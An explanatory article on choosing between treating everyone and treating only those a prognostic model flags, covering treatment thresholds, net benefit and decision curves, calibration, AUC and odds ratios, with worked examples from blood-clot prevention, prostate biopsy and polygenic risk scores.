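# Treat-all versus predict-then-treat strategies when prediction is weak

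## The choice between treating everyone and treating those a model flags

Treat-all and predict-then-treat are two strategies for preventing a bad outcome in a population when nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. Treat-all gives the preventive measure to every eligible member. Predict-then-treat uses a prognostic model, which may be anything from a checklist of points to a neural network, to estimate each member's risk, and gives the measure only to those above a cut-off. A third option, treat-none, gives it to nobody and serves as a baseline. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) argue in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a model is worth using only if it does better than both treat-all and treat-none. This can be difficult because many prognostic models are poor at distinguishing people who will have the outcome from those who won't.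 If the treatment is inexpensive and fairly safe, the harm to people a poor model leaves out can outweigh the benefit of treating fewer people. The methods for choosing between these strategies come mostly from medicine, but the same choice faces an authority deciding which buildings to inspect or which AI systems to put through costly safety testing.

### A ward, a drug and a risk score

Patients who are ill in hospital are prone to blood clots in the deep veins, most often in the legs. A clot can break loose and lodge in the lungs, which can be fatal. Injections of heparin, an anticlotting drug, reduce the risk of clots but slightly increase the risk of serious bleeding. In *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis for medical inpatients*, Davis, Goodacre and colleagues (2024) put the cost of a five-day course in England at about £24, including nursing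 time. They compared giving heparin to all patients, to none, and to those selected by a risk score. Under every strategy, patients with a high risk of bleeding or another reason to avoid heparin did not receive it, so "all" means all who could safely take it.

The widely used Padua score adds up points for risk factors such as cancer, a previous clot and reduced mobility, and flags anyone with four points or more. *Risk Assessment Models for Venous Thromboembolism in Medical Inpatients* (Häfliger, Kopp and colleagues, 2024) tested it and three other models on 1,352 patients in three Swiss hospitals. The treating doctors did not see the researchers' scores and prescribed as they saw fit. Over the next 90 days, 28 patients had a clot. The Padua score had classified the patients as follows.

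| | Clot within 90 days | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (true positives) | 628 (false positives) | 646 |
| Unflagged | 10 (false negatives) | 696 (true negatives) | 706 |
| Total | 28 | 1,324 | 1,352 |

A false positive is a flagged patient who would not have had a clot even without treatment, and a false negative is an unflagged patient who goes on to have one. About half of all the patients were already on preventive treatment, nearly always a drug, which probably prevented clots in some of them. The figure of 628 is therefore a little too high.

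The score flagged 18 of the 28 people who later developed clots, a sensitivity of 64%. It left unflagged 696 of the 1,324 who did not, a specificity of 53%. Choosing the same number of people, 646, at random would have caught about 13 of the 28 clots, about five fewer than the score did.

Both measures group patients by outcome, which nobody knows when the decision has to be made. A doctor knows only whether the patient has a flag, and so needs the rates along the table's rows. Among flagged patients, 18 of 646 (2.8%) had a clot, compared with 10 of 706 (1.4%) among unflagged patients.

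Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off, and moving it can raise one while lowering the other. In the same wards, the original Geneva score flagged two thirds of the patients and identified 23 of the 28 clots, with a specificity of only 34%. The IMPROVE score flagged 30% and identified 11, with a specificity of 70%. To compare models without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random future case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Padua score had an AUC of 0.565, so if 100 pairs each had one patient who would have a clot and one who would not, it would rank the one who would have a clot higher in 56 or 57 pairs.

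The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. Dividing every prediction by ten would not change the AUC, as Vickers and colleagues point out, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk, about 10 of them have the outcome. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. The models had almost the same AUC in two million British patients (0.771 and 0.776), but Framingham overestimated risk. At a cut-off of 20%, it flagged 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 flagged 110.

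A points score like Padua doesn't give a percentage risk until someone estimates it from data. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this for ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals in the United States. Of 4,541 patients with exactly four points, the Padua cut-off, 70 had a clot, a risk of about 1.5%.

### What makes a signal weak

A prognostic signal is weak when the risk estimates of people who will have the outcome overlap heavily with those of people who will not, so that no cut-off cleanly separates the two groups. A signal can be weak even if it identifies patients at twice the risk of the rest. It did so in the Swiss wards, yet more than a third of the clots occurred among unflagged patients, and 97% of flagged patients had none.

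Part of the score's apparent weakness may be due to treatment. If doctors gave heparin mainly to the patients who most needed it, they would have lowered the clot rate among flagged patients and made the score look less accurate than it is. Häfliger and colleagues looked separately at the 510 patients who had no preventive drug during their stay and found no improvement in accuracy, but only six of those patients had a clot, too few to rule one out. Some earlier validation studies put the AUC of such scores above 0.70, while others had results similar to the Swiss study's. The review *Genetic factors, risk prediction and AI application of thrombotic diseases* describes a validation by Moumneh in which Padua and two other scores had AUCs of only about 0.60 to 0.65, no better than age alone.

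A predictor can be reliably associated with a disease and still predict it poorly. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) collects some of the clearest examples. Among twelve genetic variants associated with type 2 diabetes, the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if there were no true association) is about 10⁻³⁴, yet a model built from all twelve has an AUC of 0.64. Two variants linked to prostate cancer, with p-values of 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴, have an AUC of 0.56, about the same as the Padua score.

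A marker can be clearly associated with a disease and still be poor at sorting individuals. A p-value measures how sure researchers can be that two groups differ on average, and with enough people in a study even a tiny difference becomes clear. Sorting individuals requires the difference to be large compared with the spread inside each group. If a yes-or-no marker multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5 and catches 80% of cases, it will also flag about 73% of the people who stay well. Even if it multiplied the odds by 10, which genetic studies almost never find, it would still flag 29% of them. A difference can also matter without being statistically significant. With only 28 clots, the gap between flagged and unflagged patients in the Swiss wards was not significant (p = 0.08), but it could still matter to patients.

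Researchers disagree about how high an AUC must be before a model is worth using. Jakobsdottir and colleagues cite suggested minimums of 0.75 for screening people at increased risk and 0.99 for detecting disease without symptoms in the general population. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject any such threshold because the AUC doesn't account for the harm errors cause. Their argument is stronger, as an example from Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, shows. Of 100 men with a suspicious blood test, 25 have an aggressive prostate cancer. A new marker flags 72 of the men and catches 22 of the cancers. Taking a biopsy from all 100 finds the other three but adds 25 needless biopsies. A urologist who would accept nine needless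 biopsies for each cancer found should therefore ignore the marker, since three cancers justify up to 27. One who would accept only four should use it, even though the marker is equally accurate in both cases.

### Present conditions, future outcomes and responses to treatment

The cancers in that example already existed when the men gave blood, so the marker is diagnostic. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. The arithmetic of the two-by-two table is the same for both, but accurate diagnosis is usually easier than accurate prognosis. A tumour leaves traces that a good test can detect. For example, ADNEX, a model that distinguishes malignant from benign ovarian tumours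 before surgery, reached an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. A clot that will form next week has left fewer traces, and whether it forms depends partly on what happens in the meantime, including what the doctors do.

Predicting who will respond to treatment is different from predicting who will have the outcome, but medical vocabulary makes the difference easy to miss. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016), a glossary from two American health agencies, calls a marker "prognostic" if it indicates how likely an outcome is and "predictive" if it identifies people for whom a particular treatment works better or worse. Most prognostic factors are not predictive, according to Hingorani, van der Windt and colleagues (2013), in *Prognosis research strategy (PROGRESS) 4*. Some predictive factors are also not prognostic. For example, certain gene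 variants alter a patient's response to the anti-clotting drug warfarin but do not affect the risk of stroke without it. The Padua score estimates only risk, so using it to allocate heparin assumes that the drug lowers everyone's risk by about the same proportion and that those at highest risk therefore gain the most.

### What the choice turns on

The choice between treating everyone and treating only the people a model flags depends on how common the outcome is, how well the treatment works, how much it burdens the people who receive it, and how likely the outcome still is among people the model doesn't flag.

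The rarer the outcome, the more people receive treatment for each one it helps, and treating only those a model flags reduces that number less than one might hope. Jakobsdottir and colleagues examined a genetic model of macular degeneration, an eye disease of old age, with a fairly good AUC of 0.79. Of the people the model flags, 30% have the disease when its prevalence is 15%, but only 3% do when its prevalence is 1.5%.

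Davis and colleagues pooled three trials and estimated that heparin roughly halves the risk of clots with symptoms, from about 34 per 1,000 patients to about 17. In *Pharmacologic Thromboprophylaxis in Medical Inpatients*, Marti, Righini and colleagues (2026) also found fewer clinically relevant clots across 22 trials. But a recent trial in more than 2,500 older inpatients found no significant difference in such clots, though it stopped early, and heparin has not been shown to lower mortality in these patients. Heparin's drawbacks are its price, sore skin and bleeding. Davis and colleagues estimated about 7 major bleeds per 1,000 patients without the drug and 10 with it, but the trials are too small to rule out that heparin causes no increase.

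Treat-all and predict-then-treat differ only in what happens to unflagged patients, since flagged patients get heparin under both, so the risk among the unflagged deserves the most attention. In the Swiss wards, 706 people were unflagged, and ten of them had a clot. If heparin halved their risk, treating them all would prevent about five clots, or one for about every 140 people treated. The injections would cost about £17,000 and cause two or three additional major bleeds. These estimates are rough because some of the 706 were already on a preventive drug.

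Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the treatment threshold, the risk at which the expected benefit of treatment equals its burden. Häfliger and colleagues cite a suggested threshold of 1%, and the unflagged patients' risk exceeded it under all four scores. Mittman and colleagues also arrive at 1.0% when they count costs, but at 0.3% when they count only health. In a survey of 214 physicians at the Cleveland hospitals, the median respondent would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one clot. By that standard, treating no one would be the best strategy, because even among the flagged patients in Switzerland, about 70 must be treated to prevent one clot. The physicians probably didn't mean this, since 61% of patients in those hospitals received a preventive drug.

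Mittman and colleagues nonetheless oppose giving heparin to everyone, because treating the patients their model doesn't flag would add little benefit. Half of the patients eligible for the drug had a predicted risk below 0.7%. Treating everyone, rather than only those at 0.9% or more, would reduce the combined number of clots and major bleeds by only one for every 1,035 additional people treated.

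## Finding the risk at which treatment pays, and comparing the strategies

A patient with a 0.7% risk of a clot should have heparin if the treatment threshold is 0.3%, but not if it is 1%. We can derive the threshold from the quantities that determine it.

Let *L* be the loss a person suffers if the outcome happens, *r* the share of outcomes that treatment prevents (the relative risk reduction), and *c* the burden of treating one person. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, which can be money or something like days of healthy life. Without treatment, a person with risk *p* expects to lose *pL*. Treatment lowers the risk to *p*(1 − *r*) but adds a burden that the person bears whatever happens, so the expected loss becomes *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *c*. Treatment pays when this is smaller than *pL*, that is, when *prL* is greater than *c*, or

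*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Suppose the outcome costs £600 and treatment prevents one case in three. Treating someone who would otherwise have had the outcome then saves £200 on average, which is *rL*. If treatment costs £10 per person, the expected saving exceeds the cost for anyone whose risk is above 10/200, or 5%. The threshold rises to 8% if treatment costs £16 and 15% if it costs £30.

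A more effective treatment has a lower threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10% but gives 1% of the people who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The threshold is 10%, because at that risk the drug prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, which offsets the side effects. If the drug cut the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. Doctors often act on thresholds like these without calculating them. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) points out, they may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when malaria is not very likely, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving chemotherapy.

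Pauker and Kassirer brought the idea into medicine in 1975 with *Therapeutic Decision Making*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient without knowing if the patient has the disease. If *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *H* is the burden *c*, and *B* is *rL* − *c* because people with the disease bear the burden too, so the threshold is again *c*/(*rL*). Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the model's assumptions: there is only one illness to consider, it has a well-defined, effective treatment, and the treatment imposes the same burden on people with and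 without the illness.

When treatment aims to prevent a future event, it is easy to count the risk twice. *L* has to be the loss if the event occurs, not that loss multiplied by the chance of the event. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the mistake with a trial of rivaroxaban, an anticlotting drug, in people who had already had a clot. Another clot occurred in 7.1% of the placebo group. The drug reduced this risk by 81% but raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.8% divided by 0.81, or 5.9%. Also multiplying the denominator by the 7.1% risk gives a threshold of 83%, far higher than any used in practice.

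### Three strategies for 1,000 people

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people will have the outcome without treatment, and that a model predicts it with a sensitivity and a specificity of 60%. The model is then about as informative as the Padua score was in the Swiss wards.

| | Future cases | Others | Total | Share who are future cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 360 | 420 | 14.3% |
| Unflagged | 40 | 540 | 580 | 6.9% |
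| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

The best strategy depends on the burden of treatment. As before, treating a future case is worth £200, so treat-all is worth 100 × £200, less the burden of treating 1,000 people. Using the model is worth 60 × £200, less the burden of treating 420 people, and treat-none is worth nothing.

| Burden per person | Treatment threshold | Treat-all | Predict-then-treat | Best strategy |
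|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 5% | £10,000 | £7,800 | Treat-all |
| £16 | 8% | £4,000 | £5,280 | Predict-then-treat |
| £30 | 15% | −£10,000 | −£600 | Treat-none |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but at a burden of £10 it does £2,200 worse than using no model. Katki (2017), in *Novel decision-theoretic and risk-stratification metrics of predictive performance*, separates a model's skill from the number of people it treats by comparing it with a random choice of the same number of people. A random 420 people would include 42 future cases, while the model's 420 include 60. The 18 additional cases are worth £3,600 whatever the burden, because the same number of people are treated either way.

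But using the model also leaves 580 people untreated. If treatment costs £10 a head, treating an average member of this population yields £20 (a tenth of £200), a net gain of £10, so leaving out 580 people at random would forfeit £5,800. Choosing them with the model recovers £3,600 of that, which leaves the model £2,200 behind treating everyone. If treatment costs £16 a head, the average net gain is only £4, so leaving out 580 people at random would forfeit £2,320. The £3,600 gained by choosing them with the model exceeds that loss, which puts the model £1,280 ahead.

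### The risk among the people left out

We can identify the best strategy without calculating these totals. As in the Swiss wards, treat-all and predict-then-treat differ only in what happens to the unflagged. If there are *N* unflagged people and a share *q* of them are future cases, treating them all gains *N*(*qrL* − *c*), which is positive exactly when *q* is above *c*/(*rL*). Treat-all therefore beats predict-then-treat whenever the outcome rate among the unflagged is above the treatment threshold.

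The same argument applies to the flagged group, the only group whose treatment differs between predict-then-treat and treat-none. Treat-none beats a model whenever the outcome rate in the flagged group is below the threshold. Hoessly (2026) proves both halves of the rule in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* and recommends it for explaining model evaluations to doctors.

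In the example, treat-all is best when the threshold is below 6.9% (a burden of £13.79), the model is best between 6.9% and 14.3%, and treat-none is best above 14.3% (£28.57). The overall outcome rate is an average of the rates in the two groups, so it lies between them. If predictions are free, any model better than chance is therefore useful to someone whose threshold equals the overall rate. At that threshold, which corresponds to a burden of £20 in the example, treating everyone gains nothing over treating no one, and the model's advantage over the better simple strategy peaks at £3,600. The advantage shrinks as the threshold moves away from the overall rate. A weak model produces two groups with similar rates, so it is useful only over a narrow range of thresholds.

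The rule also explains why the two urologists considering a new prostate cancer marker get opposite advice. Among the 28 men the marker did not flag, 10.7% had aggressive cancer. That rate is just above the 10% threshold of the urologist who would accept nine needless biopsies per cancer, and well below the 20% threshold of the one who would accept only four.

Two models can differ considerably in accuracy and still both do worse than treat-all at the same threshold. In another hypothetical study by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of the men have an aggressive cancer, and a test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. The test classifies 85% of the men correctly, compared with 60% for the model in the 1,000-person example, and 31% of the men it flags have cancer. But six of every 87 unflagged men also have cancer, a risk of 6.9%, which is the same as for the unflagged people in the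 earlier example. A doctor with a threshold of 5% should therefore biopsy everyone, just as a decision-maker with that threshold should treat all 1,000 people.

Katki's own example is testing for BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. When he wrote, British and American guidelines reserved the test for women whose family history suggested more than a 10% chance of carrying a mutation. As testing became cheaper, prominent researchers called for offering it to all women. About 0.25% of women in the general population carry a mutation, so testing everyone would take about 400 tests to find each carrier, or $200,000 to $400,000 at the prices Katki gives. Among Ashkenazi Jews the mutations are about ten times as common, and testing only the 44% of women whose predicted risk of carrying one is above 0.78% would find 80% of the carriers.

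The other 20% of carriers are among the 56% of women whom the model leaves out, and about 0.8% of those women have a mutation. For someone whose threshold for testing is a risk of 0.78%, using the model is therefore about as good as testing every Ashkenazi woman. Testing fewer women is better only for someone with a higher threshold, who might then want a higher cut-off for the model too.

### What false positives cost

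Treat-all produces the most false positives. In the example, it treats 900 people who would not have had the outcome, and the model-based strategy treats 360 of them. If every error counted equally, treat-none would be the best strategy because it makes only 100 errors, compared with 400 for the model-based strategy and 900 for treat-all.

The two kinds of error have different costs, however. A false positive costs the burden of one treatment, while a false negative costs the £200 benefit of treatment minus the burden saved. At a burden of £10 per person, treat-all's 900 false positives cost £9,000. The model's 360 false positives cost £3,600 and its 40 false negatives cost £190 each, or £7,600, for a total of £11,200. At a burden of £16, the errors cost £14,400 under treat-all and £13,120 under the model.

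The number of people treated needlessly is therefore an argument against treat-all only once someone puts a cost on each needless treatment. In the example, the 540 extra false positives outweigh the 40 extra cases only if a treatment costs more than £13.79, including side effects, anxiety and wasted time. A treatment with a small chance of killing someone may be a large burden even if its price is low.

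### Net benefit

Estimating *L*, *r* and *c* separately can be difficult. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that avoids this by starting from the threshold. They reasoned that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment reveals how the patient weighs a needless treatment against a missed case. For a threshold *t* and a population of *n* people, their measure is

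net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The last factor is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) explains this ratio using statins, which lower cholesterol. Doctors who prescribe statins at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease count the benefit to one person who would have had a heart attack or stroke as equal to the harm to nine who would not.

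Net benefit always ranks strategies in the same order as the calculation in pounds. Each true positive gains *rL* − *c* and each false positive loses *c*, so the total gain from a strategy is

true positives × (*rL* − *c*) − false positives × *c*.

Dividing this by *n*(*rL* − *c*) turns the first term into true positives / *n*. The second becomes false positives / *n*, multiplied by *c*/(*rL* − *c*). Because *t* = *c*/(*rL*), that last fraction equals *t*/(1 − *t*), and the result is the formula for net benefit. Net benefit is therefore the gain per person divided by *rL* − *c*, the net value of treating one future case. This value is positive and the same for every strategy, so dividing by it does not change their order. At a burden of £10, for example, the net benefit of treat-all is 0.0526 and that of the model is 0.0411. Multiplying each by 1,000 × £190 recovers the gains of £10,000 and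 £7,800, apart from rounding.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive net benefit in a similar way, from the profit on each true positive and the loss on each false positive. They trace the idea to C. S. Peirce, who in 1884 proposed judging a method of prediction by its average profit per prediction. Ranking strategies by their total loss from false positives and false negatives, as in the comparison above, gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that net benefit is equivalent to this loss, which decision theorists call regret, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking.

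Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. A net benefit of 0.0526 is as good as finding about 53 future cases in every 1,000 people and treating nobody needlessly. An increase of 0.01 is equivalent to one more true positive per 100 people. Millard and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* that it is also equivalent to (1 − *t*)/*t* fewer false positives, or needless treatments, per 100 people, which is 19 fewer at a threshold of 5%. In the example, at a threshold of 8%, choosing the model over treat-all is equivalent to avoiding 80 needless treatments without missing any cases. At £16 each, those 80 treatments account for the model's £1,280 advantage.

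Net benefit is measured in true positives, and readers who forget this can be misled in two ways. First, a true positive is a future case who gets treatment, and treatment may not work. With *r* at one third, treating the model's 60 true positives prevents only about 20 outcomes. Second, net benefits at different thresholds aren't comparable as amounts of money, because *rL* − *c* falls from £190 to £170 as the burden rises from £10 to £30.

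Hoessly rewrites net benefit to show the rule about flagged and unflagged people. If *s* is the share of people flagged, a model's advantage over treat-none is *s*/(1 − *t*) times the amount by which the outcome rate among the flagged exceeds the threshold *t*. Its advantage over treat-all is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*) times the amount by which the outcome rate among the unflagged is below *t*. A model's advantage therefore depends on how far each group's rate is from the threshold and how many people are in the group.

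### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each strategy. Readers find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and choose the strategy whose line is highest at that point.

Treat-none is a horizontal line at zero. If π is the share of the population that will have the outcome, the line for treat-all is

π − (1 − π) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

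At a threshold of zero, false positives carry no weight and the net benefit of treat-all is π, the maximum for any strategy. As the threshold rises, the line falls more and more steeply, crossing zero where the threshold equals π and continuing downward without limit. A perfect model would have a horizontal line at π, because it would identify every case with no false positives.

In the 1,000-person example, the line for treat-all starts at 0.10 and crosses zero at a threshold risk of 10%. The model's line starts at 0.06 because the model misses 40 cases, but it falls more slowly because the model produces fewer false positives. The two lines cross at 6.9%, and the model's line reaches zero at 14.3%.

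This model gives a yes-or-no flag, so its sensitivity and specificity are the same all along the curve. For a model that predicts a percentage risk, each point on the curve shows the result of treating everyone whose predicted risk is at or above that threshold, so both measures change along the curve. Rousson and Zumbrunn drew curves for two such models using data on 4,658 people from the American Framingham Heart Study. Within 30 years, 30% of these people had died of coronary heart disease. A model using only cholesterol did better than both simple strategies at thresholds between about 15% and 35%. Adding age, sex, body mass index and blood pressure extended the range to about 50%. At low thresholds, even the fuller model had no visible advantage over treating everyone.

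If a model's percentage risks are well calibrated and its cut-off is the decision-maker's own threshold, it shouldn't on average do worse than treat-all, because the people it leaves untreated really are below the threshold. A weak model used at a low threshold puts nearly everyone above it, which amounts to treat-all. A poorly calibrated model can do worse than treat-all if its predictions are too low, because some people whose true risk is above the threshold go untreated. If its predictions are too high, it can do worse than treat-none, because it flags more people at low risk for treatment. The NICE Framingham model, whose predictions were too high, had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used cut-off, according to Vickers and colleagues.

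A perfectly calibrated yes-or-no flag can still do worse than treat-all, because its designer may have chosen the cut-off with a different treatment threshold in mind. The flag in the example separates people into two groups, with predicted risks of 6.9% and 14.3%. A decision-maker with a 5% threshold who knew those figures would treat both groups. If the underlying score is available, a lower cut-off may do better than the original flag or treat-all.

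### Objections to net benefit

People disagree about how bad an outcome or a treatment is, but a net benefit calculation applies one threshold to everyone. For patients who think a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold for taking rivaroxaban was a 5.9% risk of another clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate a threshold of only 0.3% for patients who would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot.

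Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers need only a range of thresholds that covers reasonable preferences, not a single correct one. In their example, a urologist thinks nobody with less than a 5% risk of aggressive cancer should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. If one strategy has the highest net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 20%, people with different values can agree on it. If nobody can say whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low, the model is no use for making decisions.

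This is a good answer as long as the lines don't cross within the range. When they do, using one strategy for everybody is wasteful. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in the example put the burden of treatment at £10 and the other half at £24, and both halves have the same risks. Treating everyone gains £3,000, and treating only the people the model flags gains £4,860. Treating everyone in the first half, but only flagged people in the second, gains £5,960. Where it is easy to ask people what they prefer, it is worth asking before choosing between the strategies.

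Some researchers instead average net benefit over the range of thresholds. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) criticises this for assuming that people's thresholds differ only because needless treatment harms some more than others, when they may also differ because some have more to lose from the outcome. If treatment costs one person £10 and another £16, and treating a future case is worth £200 to the first and £320 to the second, both have a threshold of 5%. Failing to treat a future case costs the first person £190 and the second £304, but the average gives them equal weight.

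Another objection is that net benefit adds up gains and losses regardless of who experiences them. At £10 a head, treat-all burdens 1,000 people so that about 33 of them avoid the outcome. Someone who has a bad reaction to a drug they never needed may not care that the net benefit is positive. Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people accept such reasoning more readily for populations than for individuals, and that doctors are reluctant to let costs influence how they treat a patient.

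The usual defence of treat-all is that nobody knows in advance who will benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that an individual's risk is ultimately unknowable, so decisions have to rely on what happens in groups. An unflagged person in the example has a 6.9% risk, and treatment gives that person an expected benefit of £13.79 for a burden of £10. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, treat-all is therefore good for each person as well as on average. This defence is much weaker when some people can be identified in advance as likely to lose from treatment. If side effects fall mainly on frail patients, for example, those patients may lose even when the average is positive, and they need a separate calculation with a higher burden. Vickers and colleagues regard net benefit as a way to decide whether doctors should use a model, and they expect doctors and patients to keep making individual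 decisions together.

Researchers also disagree about what to do when the data are uncertain. A sample with 40 cases among 580 unflagged people is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 9%. At a threshold of 8%, the model looks better than treat-all, but a larger study could reverse the result. Hoessly advises researchers to display this uncertainty, for instance as a band around each curve. Vickers and colleagues maintain that it usually shouldn't affect the choice, because a doctor with a patient to treat can't wait for more data. They compare the decision to hurrying home when one bus has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35. The traveler should take the faster bus, even if the difference is not statistically significant.

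Their argument is persuasive for the immediate decision. Requiring a statistically significant difference would favor whichever strategy was already in use, even if the evidence favored the other one. Uncertainty matters more when deciding whether to collect further data, and researchers can estimate how much a new validation study would improve the choice. But choosing the strategy with the highest estimated net benefit makes sense only if the estimates are unbiased. A model nearly always performs better in the patients used to build it than in new ones, so researchers need to correct its net benefit before comparing it with that of treat-all, which depends only on the outcome rate and the threshold.

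## Measuring how much a weak signal can separate people

The flag in the 1,000-person example has one sensitivity and one specificity, but most prognostic models produce a score, and users can set the cut-off anywhere. A weak score may do much worse than treat-all at one cut-off and slightly better at another. Its best possible performance depends on how much the scores of future cases overlap with everyone else's.

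### Two overlapping curves

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, both among people who will have the outcome and among those who won't, and that the two curves are equally wide. The only thing that then distinguishes a strong score from a weak one is the distance between the two peaks. Call this distance *d* and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The AUC is

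AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its peak.

An AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a *d* of 0.51, so the peaks are only half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off that flags 5% of non-cases is 1.645 standard deviations above their peak, and only 13% of future cases score that high. A cut-off low enough to catch 95% of cases also flags 87% of non-cases. With an AUC of 0.90, the peaks are 1.81 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off that flags 5% of non-cases catches 57% of cases. Catching 95% of cases still requires flagging 43% of non-cases.

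*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) applied this model to 926 polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a disease. It converted the published AUCs and odds ratios into the share of cases that each score would catch while flagging 5% of non-cases. The median score would catch 11%. A score would need an AUC of 0.96 to catch 80%, but the median AUC was 0.65. About one in nine AUCs exceeded 0.8, mostly for a few autoimmune diseases in which variants in one region of the genome have large effects.

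Bell curves suit polygenic scores because a sum of many small, independent effects tends towards a normal distribution. They fit a short checklist of risk factors less well. A score with a long tail of very high values might pick out a few people at great risk despite a modest AUC, so researchers who have the actual distributions should use those instead of assuming bell curves.

### Why a large odds ratio can mislead

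Many studies of risk factors report an odds ratio instead of a detection rate. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. In *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?*, Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999) warned that a risk factor must be very strongly associated with a disease to be useful for screening, and that few people recognised this.

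For a yes-or-no marker, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, give the relationship as

odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

Oestrogen replacement therapy without a second hormone to balance it roughly triples the odds of cancer of the womb lining. Epidemiologists consider that a strong risk factor. But a marker with an odds ratio of 3 that flags 10% of non-cases catches only 25% of cases, and a marker with the same odds ratio that catches 80% of cases flags 57% of non-cases. The odds ratio alone therefore can't show how well a marker would separate people who will get the disease from those who won't.

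Comparing the extremes of a score produces much larger ratios. Hingorani and colleagues calculate that the odds of coronary artery disease are 13 times as high among people in the top 1% of a typical polygenic score as among those in the bottom 1%. The ratio is 7 for the top and bottom 5%, 4 for the top and bottom fifths, and 3 for the top and bottom quarters. The same score detects only 12% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. These comparisons leave out the people in the middle, whom a screening programme must also classify. In the overlap model, the odds of disease can be more than 50 times as high in the top fifth of a score as in the bottom fifth, while the score still detects only 40% of cases at the same false positive rate.

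Adding a second predictor can improve detection only slightly, even when it is clearly associated with the disease. In data that Pepe and colleagues analysed, blood levels of CA-19-9, a marker for pancreatic cancer, identified 68% of cases, again with 5% false positives. A second marker, CA-125, had a statistically significant odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002) after they accounted for CA-19-9. Using both markers raised the detection rate to 71%.

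Cholesterol and blood pressure each detect about 15% of future heart disease events at the same false positive rate, according to *The efficacy of combining several risk factors as a screening test*. Reaching 80% would take about 15 or 20 such factors. In the overlap model, combining *k* independent, equally strong risk factors multiplies the separation between the curves by √*k*. A detection rate of 15% corresponds to a separation of 0.61 standard deviations and a rate of 80% to 2.49, about four times as much, so reaching 80% takes about 17 factors. Real risk factors are often correlated, so 17 may not be enough.

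### Most cases can come from people at modest risk

A high-risk group may contribute few of the cases because it is small. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern, now known as the prevention paradox, in *Strategy of prevention* (1981). In data on Down's syndrome that Rose later used, women under 30 had half of the affected babies because there were so many of these women, even though each woman's risk was low. Women aged 40 and over were at much higher risk but had only 13% of the affected babies.

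The same is true of polygenic scores. Among people aged 50, the 2.5% with the highest scores for coronary artery disease have a ten-year risk of about 12%, compared with an average of 5%. But Hingorani and colleagues estimate that only 7% of cases occur in this group, so even preventing all of them would leave the other 93%.

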